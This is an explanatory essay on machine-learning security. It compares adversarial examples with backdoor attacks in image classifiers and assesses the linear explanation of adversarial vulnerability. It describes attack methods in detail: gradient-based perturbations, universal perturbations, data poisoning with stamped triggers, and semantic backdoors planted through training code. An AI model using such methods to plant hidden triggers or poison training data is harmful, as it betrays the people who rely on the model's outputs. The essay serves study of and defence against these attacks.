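# Backdoors and adversarial examples in neural networks: how far they resemble each other, and what the linear explanation covers

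## Adversarial examples, backdoors and the claim that they are alike

Adversarial examples and backdoors both let an attacker make a trained neural network give a wrong answer. An adversarial example is an ordinary input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, that the attacker has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The attacker does not alter the network. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in the network during training or by editing its weights. The network works normally unless the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give an answer the attacker picked in advance.

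Adversarial examples and backdoors can both make a network output "speed limit" when it sees a stop sign with a small mark on it. It is harder to establish whether they also share a cause. The best-known candidate is the linear explanation, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed in 2014 to account for adversarial examples. According to this explanation, networks respond almost linearly to inputs with very many dimensions, so many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. If it also covered backdoors, much of what researchers know about one attack would apply to the other.

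### The classifier, its loss and the size of a change

A classifier is a function F with many adjustable numbers θ, called weights. Its input is an image, written as a vector x with one entry per pixel (three per pixel for a colour image), and its output is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. Each layer of the network applies a linear step, multiplying the previous layer's outputs by weights and adding constants, and then passes each result through a simple non-linear function.

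The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when a model with weights θ gives a low probability to the correct label y for input x. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust θ until the average loss over many labelled examples is low. Anyone who has the weights can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which gives for each pixel the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.

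Two measures of the size of a change recur. The max norm is the largest change to any single input value. The 2-norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank changes in opposite orders. In a greyscale image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1 and a 2-norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both measures, so this change is larger by the max norm but smaller by the 2-norm. An attacker's budget, ε, is an upper limit on one of these norms.

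### Changing the input of a fixed model

In an attack at test time, training is over and θ stays fixed. The attacker takes an input x with correct label y and searches for a perturbation δ that solves

max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If the loss rises far enough, the model predicts a wrong label instead of y. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, called the target label, lowers the loss for that label instead. The idea is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces demonstrations against linear spam filters to 2004 and credits two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, with independently finding the gradient-based search in 2013.

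The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, takes a single step. It moves every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the result back inside the budget whenever it strays out (the operation Π):

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. For individual test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the allowed perturbation range, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence about gradient searches, but it cannot rule out rare points with higher loss that such searches miss.

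The same group built the attack into a training procedure, adversarial training. Each step first runs the attack against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Formally, training seeks the θ that minimises the average of the maximum above. Mądry and colleagues reported that accuracy under their strongest attacks was more than 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. NIST still lists adversarial training among the most promising defences, but notes that it lowers accuracy.

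PGD has to search for a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) tested whether a single fixed perturbation could fool a network on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images and checks whether the current perturbation changes each image's label. If it doesn't, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that would move the image across the decision boundary (the surface at which the predicted label changes), then shrinks the total to fit the size limit. With 10,000 training images and a max norm limit of 10, on images whose average max norm is about 250, the perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of unseen images across six networks. Perturbations made for one network also transferred to others, changing labels at rates from about 39% to 74%.

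### Changing the model first

In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the network a second rule during training, and after deployment the attacker or an accomplice shows it the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the standard demonstration. It considers a user who hands training to an outside company, tests the returned model on held-out images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The attacker therefore needs a network that does well on clean images and fails on triggered ones.

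They got there by data poisoning. The attacker copies some fraction of the training images, stamps a small pattern on each copy, gives the copies the label of the attacker's choice, and adds them to the training set. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, write the stamping as a blend. With a mask m that holds a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel, a pattern p, and ⊗ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the poisoned image is

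x′ = (1 − m) ⊗ x + m ⊗ p.

The network then learns the backdoor through ordinary training on the mixed set. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the trigger is the only part of a poisoned image that predicts its false label, and that it is easy to learn, so the network comes to rely on it.

On MNIST, Gu and colleagues used as a trigger either one bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in clean digits. One version of the attack aimed to make the network label every triggered digit i as i + 1. The backdoored network mislabelled more than 99% of triggered images as intended, while its error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network without the backdoor. The attack still worked when only 10% of the training images carried the trigger. Later attacks have poisoned as little as 0.5% of the images, the low end of a range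 that reaches 50% in the published settings that Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) collected in *SoK*. In their own tests on 11,120 backdoored models, the size of the trigger mattered more than the share of poisoned images.

The better-known experiment in *BadNets* used traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the backdoored networks labelled 90% to 94% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. A real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note also fooled the yellow-square network. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the 90.0% achieved by a network without the backdoor. With the bomb sticker, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class might have noticed. The backdoor also survived partial retraining. After a user adapted the network to Swedish signs, its accuracy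 was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a stronger version of the attack, in which the attacker first amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger.

A learned trigger can depend heavily on its exact position. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a 3 × 3 patch in a fixed corner, then moved the patch by two or three pixels at test time. The attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that receive the target label, fell from 100% to below 50%. This seems to conflict with *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), which lists robustness to viewpoint and lighting among the advantages of backdoors over adversarial examples. Both can be right, because the attacker decides what the network learns. Randomly shifting and scaling the poisoned images during training made Li and colleagues' triggers far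 more robust. The Post-it attack probably worked for a similar reason, since the stickers in its training images varied in size and position with the signs that carried them.

### Who controls what, and when

The attacks differ most in what the attacker must be able to do. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model fully and black-box if the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs.

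| Attack | Change before deployment | Knowledge of the model | Action at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | None | Weights and gradients, answers to queries, or a substitute model | Computes a new perturbation for each input |
| Universal perturbation | None | The same, but only while computing the perturbation | Adds one fixed perturbation to any input |
| Backdoor by data poisoning | Adds stamped images to the training data, usually with false labels | None needed | Applies the trigger |
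| Backdoor by outsourced training | Runs the training, or sets the weights directly | Complete | Applies the trigger |
| Backdoor by code poisoning | Alters the code that computes the loss | The task and likely network designs | Applies the trigger, or does nothing |

NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. This is true of backdoors triggered by stickers or pixel patterns, but not of every backdoor, as the last row of the table shows. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) built "semantic" backdoors, whose triggers already occur in natural inputs. One made a model classify every review that contained a certain name as positive, so anyone who writes the name sets off the backdoor and the attacker need not change the input.

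### Backdoors as "weaker versions" of universal perturbations

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also made the most pointed comparison between the two attacks. They called earlier backdoors "weaker versions" of universal adversarial perturbations and complained that most backdoor papers did not mention the connection. They considered pixel-pattern backdoors weaker because the attacker has to change both the model and the input, whereas a universal perturbation achieves the same effect by changing only the input.

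"Weaker" here refers to the attacker's position, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov rank backdoors higher in other respects. A trigger can be a single pixel, even in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It can also switch a model to another task, as in their face-counting network, which covertly identified particular people. An adversarial perturbation can also make a network perform a different task, but in the case they cite it covered almost 90% of the image.

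The comparison also somewhat overstates what universal perturbations do by describing them as sending any input to a label of the attacker's choice. That is true of adversarial patches, which are related but visible and targeted. The perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues only had to change the label, and the wrong answers gathered around a few dominant labels that nobody had chosen in advance. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* adds that the same backdoor trigger works on any model trained on the poisoned data, whereas adversarial perturbations become less effective when they must work on many inputs and many models.

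Still, some attacks both find a weakness and plant one. In model merging, where engineers combine the weights of several fine-tuned models into one, the strongest backdoor attacks optimise their trigger against the clean pre-trained model. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) calls such triggers "inherent", because they exploit adversarial weaknesses already in the clean model, and contrasts them with "injected" ones. An inherent trigger is an adversarial perturbation that the attacker then reinforces by training.

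### Four claims inside the resemblance

The statement that backdoors and adversarial examples are alike bundles together several claims that could be true or false separately.

1. Both attacks use a small change to the input with a large effect. *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) names this as the shared feature. But "small" shifts its meaning. An adversarial perturbation typically alters very many pixels by very little, while a patch alters a few pixels by a lot and can lie far outside any usual max-norm budget. The smallness also has a different source. In a test-time attack it is a constraint on the search. In a backdoor it is a convenience, since training can attach the target label to almost any pattern, and some published triggers cover a quarter of the image.

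2. Both act along a direction that many inputs share. For backdoors the same comparison describes a shift of fixed direction and distance, which is true of a trigger that the attacker adds to the image. A patch that replaces pixels produces the change m ⊗ (p − x), which depends on the image underneath, so a common direction, if there is one, may appear only in the network's internal activations. For adversarial examples the evidence comes from universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the shortest perturbation for each of many images and found that most of these vectors lay close to a subspace of few dimensions. A random vector from the 100 leading directions fooled a network on 38% of new images, against 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole space. In a linear classifier with two classes the sharing is exact, because the boundary is flat and the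 shortest way across it is parallel for every input.

3. The same search can find both. Trigger inversion, which looks in a trained model for a small pattern that sends most inputs to one label, is on Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's account the search for the smallest adversarial patch under another name. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) describes a planted trigger as a shortcut across the decision boundary, of the kind that a search for universal perturbations looks for. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that adversarial examples made against a backdoored model produce internal features similar to those of triggered images. Even so, a search that returns a small pattern does not by itself reveal whether anyone put it there.

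4. A defence against one attack should bear on the other. Gu and colleagues expected the opposite. They regarded adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models" and thought backdoors would outlast any cure, because recognising a property of the input and responding to it is what a network is for. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov answer with a point of logic. If someone proves that no change within a given budget can alter a model's output on an input, then no trigger within that budget can alter it either, whoever planted it. The guarantee stops at the budget, and semantic triggers and physical objects lie outside it. Adversarial training offers no such proof, so its effect on backdoors is a matter for experiment.

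## The argument that linear behaviour causes adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and reported most of the facts that an explanation has to cover. It also contained a guess at the cause, which the linear explanation later replaced. Two of the three people who proposed the linear explanation, Goodfellow and Szegedy, had also worked on the earlier paper.

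### The first findings and the pocket hypothesis

For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network assign l:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to x + r receiving label l and every pixel of x + r staying between 0 and 1.

Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, and adjusted the weighting until the label changed. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 photographs, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

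On MNIST, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel brought the accuracy of two small networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. So adversarial examples lie very close to every image, but random sampling almost never finds them.

The altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to create them. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained a network of the same design on each. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the images altered to fool the first, against 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the same changes from 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size.

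As a tentative explanation, they suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, so a test set almost never contains one, but that these pockets are so densely spread that nearly every test image has one nearby. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which have zero probability of turning up in a random draw from the number line yet lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made the analogy concrete with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers correctly, except that it gives every rational number the wrong sign. This classifier would pass any random test, even though every number would have an error right beside it. As Tanay and Griffin point out, the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a rule.

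The usual explanation for adversarial examples was that deep networks are extremely non-linear, a phrase that comes from later descriptions of the hypothesis. The 2013 paper does call a network's output a highly non-linear function of its input, but it gives no mechanism by which non-linearity would produce pockets of adversarial examples. One of its results also fits the explanation poorly. Three of its MNIST classifiers were softmax regressions, which compute one weighted sum of the pixels for each class and convert the sums into probabilities. These models have no hidden layers, and flat surfaces separate their classes, so they cannot contain such pockets. Yet the softmax regression with the lightest penalty on its weights needed an average change of only 0.062 per pixel to misclassify images, about the same as the networks.

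### The calculation for a linear model

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with the linear case and the limited precision of the data. An image stored with 8 bits per pixel discards every difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react when each pixel changes by less than that.

Take a classifier with two classes that computes a score w·x + b and chooses the class by the sign of the score. Here w holds one weight per input value, b is a constant, and w·x means w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding a perturbation δ to the input gives

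w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ.

The attacker wants w·δ to be as large as possible while no single entry of δ exceeds ε in size. (To lower the score, reverse every sign.) Each entry contributes wᵢδᵢ to the sum, independently of the others, and this contribution is at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that maximum by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The best perturbation is therefore

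δ = ε · sign(w),

and it moves the score by

w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average absolute weight. (The published formula for δ leaves out the ε, but the result εmn includes it.) The max norm of δ is ε however many inputs there are, while the shift in the score grows in proportion to n as long as m stays the same.

Suppose that m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, or eight brightness steps. The score then moves by about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, and by about 47 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528. In logistic regression, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so a shift of 0.96 would lower the confidence of a prediction from 70% to 47%, barely reversing it. A shift of 47 would reverse a prediction made at odds of a billion billion to one.

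Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect, because most of the contributions cancel when each pixel moves up or down by ε at random. With all weights of magnitude 0.01, the typical shift is εm√n, which is 0.017 for the small image and 0.12 for the large one. The aligned perturbation is √n times as effective, which is about 55 times for the small image and 388 times for the large one. This accounts for why Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example close to every input, and why random sampling misses it.

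Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding one message inside another. The model responds to whatever part of the image aligns with its weights, even if other parts are much stronger. Tanay and Griffin object that the clean score w·x can also grow with n, in which case the shift stays the same size relative to the score.

The term w·δ does not contain x, so the same δ moves the score of every input by the same amount. A backdoor attacker wants a trigger to do the same, but with a backdoor, training fits the weights to the trigger.

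### From a linear model to a network

A deep network is not a linear model, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that networks are still too linear to resist the perturbations that defeat linear models. They reasoned that engineers build networks to be nearly linear because this makes them easier to train. The most common non-linear step, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Engineers tune even sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped response, so that they usually operate on the fairly straight middle part of the curve.

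If the loss is nearly linear around x, then

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

Only the last term depends on δ, and it has the same form as w·δ, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best δ is therefore ε times the sign of the gradient. This is the FGSM step, so FGSM follows from the linear explanation. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass, while the L-BFGS search takes many.

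For ReLU networks, part of this reasoning can be made exact. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and is perfectly linear (plus a constant) inside each one. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove a theorem for a network with two classes and a score Φ(x) whose sign decides the class. Inside the region that contains x, the shortest route to a score of zero has length

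|Φ(x)| / ‖∇Φ(x)‖₂.

A step slightly longer than this, along the gradient in the direction that moves the score towards zero, produces an adversarial example if the linear region around x extends further than the step and the nearest input with a different correct label is also further away. The theorem does not establish that a trained network's regions are large enough. The step might also cross several small regions while the network still responds almost linearly, if its slope barely changes from one region to the next. Either way, researchers have to measure how linear a trained network is near its data.

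### What a single step did

Goodfellow and colleagues treated the success of FGSM as evidence for their account. The simplest case was a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM is exact for this model because the loss always rises as the score moves towards the wrong class. The model's error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25. They then ran the attack on ten-class models.

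| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The best-known example comes from ImageNet. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and, after one step with ε = 0.007, "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The change was about the size of the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow's later article for general readers, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, added that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture and existed only in the more precise numbers that the network received as input.

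The panda thus fits the opening argument about precision, but it is one picture. The MNIST figures cover a whole test set, but at ε = 0.25 each pixel changes by about 64 times the smallest 8-bit step. Goodfellow and colleagues justified so large a change on the grounds that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so a good classifier should tolerate sizeable shifts in grey. People also read the altered digits without difficulty. The justification is reasonable, but the MNIST results then show that visible changes in a particular direction cause errors, rather than that imperceptible changes add up.

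A successful single step shows that the gradient at x gives a harmful direction, but not that the loss rises in a straight line along it. To check for linearity, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction, using a range of negative and positive values of ε, and recorded a maxout network's ten class scores before their conversion into probabilities. The scores followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The network classified the image correctly only in a narrow band around the original, and beyond that band the wrong answers stayed stable over a wide range of ε.

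A maxout network consists of linear pieces, so its scores along any line must be piecewise linear. The trace also showed that the pieces were long and the wrong answer was stable, which the architecture did not guarantee. If adversarial examples sat in fine pockets, the network should have alternated between right and wrong answers as ε grew. The trace is therefore strong evidence against pockets, but only for that one digit and direction. Goodfellow's later article describes a similar trace for a picture of a car, with the perturbation scaled from −10 to +10, and reports that the scores were linear "far from the data". This helps to explain why networks are overconfident about strange inputs, but the effect of small perturbations depends on how the network behaves close to the data.

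### Training against the attack

A single step is also fast enough to use in adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the loss for the clean image and the loss for the same image after an FGSM step. With ε = 0.25, this training reduced a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

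"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a control that separates the direction of the change from its size. One network trained on images with every pixel randomly shifted up or down by 0.25, and another on images with each pixel shifted by a random amount of up to 0.25. Their error rates under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as with no special training. This is expected, because random noise has an average dot product of zero with any fixed weight vector, so training on it hardly ever exposes the model to the change that hurts it.

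Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits, reducing test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training. With adversarial training, and with the length of training chosen by the error on adversarial images, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs.

A linear model has much less to gain. For logistic regression with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the loss on the worst perturbed input can be written down exactly:

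log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker simply subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the model's margin, y(w·x + b), which measures how far the score is on the correct side of zero. The model can reduce the loss of margin by shrinking its weights, but smaller weights also bring the clean scores of the classes closer together. It cannot be flat around each training image and still give different answers for different images. A network with a hidden layer can, in principle, because with enough units it can approximate any reasonable function. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore thought it somewhat misguided to single out deep networks as vulnerable. Ordinary training just never asks them to be flat near the data.

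The drop to 17.9% is consistent with the network having learned such a function, but the test used the same one-step attack as the training. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), strongly discourages using FGSM for either attack or defence and recommends PGD instead. A single step works only if the gradient at x predicts the model's behaviour in the surrounding region, and according to the notes it is often a poor way to find the largest loss. The 17.9% is therefore the error rate under one attack, and a stronger attack could find more mistakes.

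### Why perturbations transfer between models

Transfer was the hardest fact for the pocket hypothesis to explain. If each network had its own irregular pockets, there would be little reason to expect two networks to fail on the same altered image, and even less to expect them to give it the same wrong label.

According to the linear explanation, a perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the gradient of the loss and enough length, so it does not have to hit a precise point. Two networks that have learned similar functions have similar gradients, so a perturbation made for one will usually have a positive, though smaller, dot product with the gradient of the other. Lengthening the perturbation should make up for some of the difference. The 2013 experiment with two halves of MNIST fits this well, since lengthening the perturbations raised the second network's error from 5.9% to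 43%.

To explain why models also agree on the wrong label, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of that data, so the networks would have the same weaknesses.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and testing two shallow models on them: a softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only when the input is near one of its stored centres. On the images that the maxout network misclassified, the softmax regression gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap arises because the two shallow models make mistakes at different rates. When they counted only the images that both the maxout network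 and the shallow model misclassified, the labels matched 84.6% of the time for the softmax regression and 54.3% for the RBF network.

The difference of 30 percentage points is the part of the result that supports their hypothesis. The 54.3% also needs an explanation, because two models that guessed evenly and independently among the nine wrong labels would agree about 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took the high figure as a sign that the RBF network itself behaves partly like a linear model, since it also agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time. A simpler possibility is that some digits look alike, and almost any classifier may mistake a damaged 4 for a 9. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not account for every mistake that transfers.

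### Models that respond less linearly

If linearity is the problem, models that respond less linearly should fare better. The shallow RBF network still mislabelled 55.4% of the images under FGSM with ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images, so a user could have rejected the doubtful answers. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" in this limited sense.

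The same contrast appeared with inputs that belong to no class. They generated 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50%. A maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, softmax regression on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves further from the data, while an RBF response shrinks towards zero. Because these images are nowhere near real digits, they show how linear models extrapolate but not how the models respond to perturbations within a small budget.

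Two alternatives that kept the near-linear response did not help. The first was a model trained to learn what digits look like as well as how to label them. It misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of digits under attack. The second averaged twelve maxout networks with different random starting points, in case each had different weaknesses. The group misclassified 91.1% of images when the attack was designed against all twelve networks, and 87.9% when it was designed against only one. The linear explanation accounts for this because the average of several linear functions is itself linear, and if the functions are similar, their weights do not cancel.

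Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their comparison with RBF networks. RBF units cope badly with ordinary variation, such as a shifted or rotated digit, so they generalise poorly. The group tried to build deep networks from RBF and other quadratic units, but every version non-linear enough to resist the attack also had a high error on its own training data. They concluded that models that are easy to train are easy to perturb. But they never had two models that matched in accuracy and differed only in how linear they were.

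### Sufficient cause and primary cause

Goodfellow and colleagues write in their introduction that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples, but in their abstract they call it the "primary cause" of neural networks' vulnerability. The second claim is much stronger, and most of their evidence supports only the first.

The calculation nearly proves that linear behaviour is sufficient to cause adversarial examples in linear models. The attack changes the label of x whenever εmn is larger than |w·x + b|, and the result is an adversarial example if a person would still give the changed input its old label. This is likely, but not certain, when there are many inputs with a fair amount of weight on each. Tanay and Griffin constructed a linear problem with 10,000 pixels in which no adversarial examples arise. So the claim should be that linear behaviour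 is sufficient when the weights are large enough in total compared with the margin. For networks, the response must also stay nearly linear up to the edge of the perturbation budget.

Calling linearity the primary cause means that it contributes more than anything else to the vulnerability of trained networks. A successful FGSM step cannot establish this, because a network might be linear enough for one step to work on many images and also have curved boundaries that a longer search could exploit on the rest. The best evidence would come from removing the linearity and changing nothing else, but the training difficulties prevented that experiment. When they sum up the transfer test, Goodfellow and colleagues more cautiously call linear behaviour "a major cause" of transfer, which fits their evidence better. In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow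 (2016) still presented "excessive linearity" as the alternative to overfitting and described the responses of modern networks as "nearly linear" in practice.

### What the argument predicts

The linear explanation can be tested. If it is right, the direction of a perturbation should matter more than the exact point it reaches. An image pushed along a harmful direction should stay misclassified over a long, continuous range of perturbation sizes, and small random changes to the altered image should seldom restore the right label. If the errors came and went as the perturbation grew, that would suggest that adversarial examples lie in small pockets instead.

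One gradient step should also raise the loss nearly as much as many steps do. In a perfectly linear model, PGD could not improve on FGSM, because the gradient would be the same everywhere. In a network, any extra loss that PGD finds within the same perturbation budget measures how far the network departs from linearity. A small gap would support the strong claim, while a large one would mean that linearity explains only part of the vulnerability.

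If networks behave linearly, a perturbation that works on one input should also work on others. With two classes and a linear score, it shifts the score by the same amount on every input. With ten classes, each pair of classes has its own weight vector, so a perturbation that turns 4s into 9s need not cause a 7 to be misclassified. For networks, this transfer depends on the gradients at different images pointing in similar directions, which researchers can measure.

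If linear behaviour causes adversarial examples, perturbations made for one model should also fool other models, and more often when the models have learned similar weights. Shared linear structure should predict this transfer better than a shared architecture does. Models that respond less linearly should be harder to fool with perturbations made for other models, even when their accuracy on clean images is the same.

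## Tests that the linear explanation passes and fails

Tanay and Griffin raised three objections to the linear explanation and tested them on linear classifiers, the models it should fit best. They argued that extra pixels do not make a classifier easier to fool, that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples, and that the images that fool linear classifiers look different from those that fool deep networks. They used a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary placed to leave a wide margin on both sides.

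### Whether more pixels help the attacker

The first objection was that the clean score w·x grows with the number of inputs, n, as fast as the attacker's shift of εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. To check this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged the 3s and 7s in MNIST from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel in both versions, and trained an SVM on each. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making the SVMs misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with a 2-norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, these perturbations change each pixel by about 0.16 at both sizes, and the damage to the digits looks the same, so the attacker gained almost nothing from having 51 times as many pixels.

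Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, took this as proof that the linear explanation is wrong about dimension. That conclusion is too strong, because interpolated pixels add almost no new information.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that every weight is either +m or −m. The variations partly cancel, so the ordinary spread of the scores (their standard deviation) is 0.25m√n. The attacker's changes all push the same way and add up to εmn. The ratio of the attacker's shift to the ordinary spread is therefore

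ε√n / 0.25.

With ε = 8/255, the ratio of the attacker's shift to the spread is about 7 for a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) and about 49 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph (n = 150,528). Enlarging an image by copying each pixel k times doesn't change the ratio, because the copies vary together and so the spread grows by a factor of k, as does the attacker's shift. The enlarged digits are close to this second case, so the linear explanation would not have predicted much of an increase.

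Tanay and Griffin are right about another case, in which every pixel's average value is s above the midpoint for one class and s below it for the other. The average margin is then smn, and the attacker can overcome it only if ε is larger than s, however many pixels there are. But with many independent pixels, a classifier can be very accurate even when s is tiny. If s = 0.01, about two and a half brightness steps, the average margin on a CIFAR-sized image is 2.2 times the spread of the scores, which gives an accuracy of almost 99% if the scores follow a bell curve. A perturbation of 8/255 is three times as large as s and would reverse the label of the average image. High dimension therefore makes a classifier vulnerable by allowing it to be accurate using differences that are each smaller than ε.

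In real photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the pixels are neither fully independent nor copies of one another. The number of pixels alone is therefore a poor predictor of how vulnerable a classifier is.

### A linear classifier with nothing to exploit

To support the second objection, Tanay and Griffin created two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. They trained an SVM on 5,000 images of each class, and it classified new images perfectly. Its weights were close to zero on the left and equal on the right.

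To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the entire right half grey, and a person would also place the result between the classes. Going further produces an image that belongs to the other class. In the notation of the calculation above, s is 0.5 on each of 5,000 pixels, so a budget of 8/255 covers only about a sixteenth of the distance.

Tanay and Griffin conceded that such an artificial problem might not persuade many readers. It does refute the literal claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples. It counts much less against the weaker statement, also made by Goodfellow and colleagues, that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs.

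The third objection is that the perturbations look different in linear models and deep networks. Fooling a linear classifier of 3s and 7s takes a plainly visible change that resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbation that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon was invisible in the image and looked like noise when viewed on its own. Tanay and Griffin concluded that the failures of linear models on MNIST do not help explain those of deep networks on ImageNet.

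This comparison changes the dataset and the model at the same time. On MNIST alone, Szegedy and colleagues found that a softmax regression with a very light penalty on its weights could be fooled by changes about as small as those that fooled their networks. So linear models do not always need large perturbations. Tanay and Griffin's later experiments support this and suggest why some linear models need larger perturbations than others.

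### Boundaries that lean towards the data

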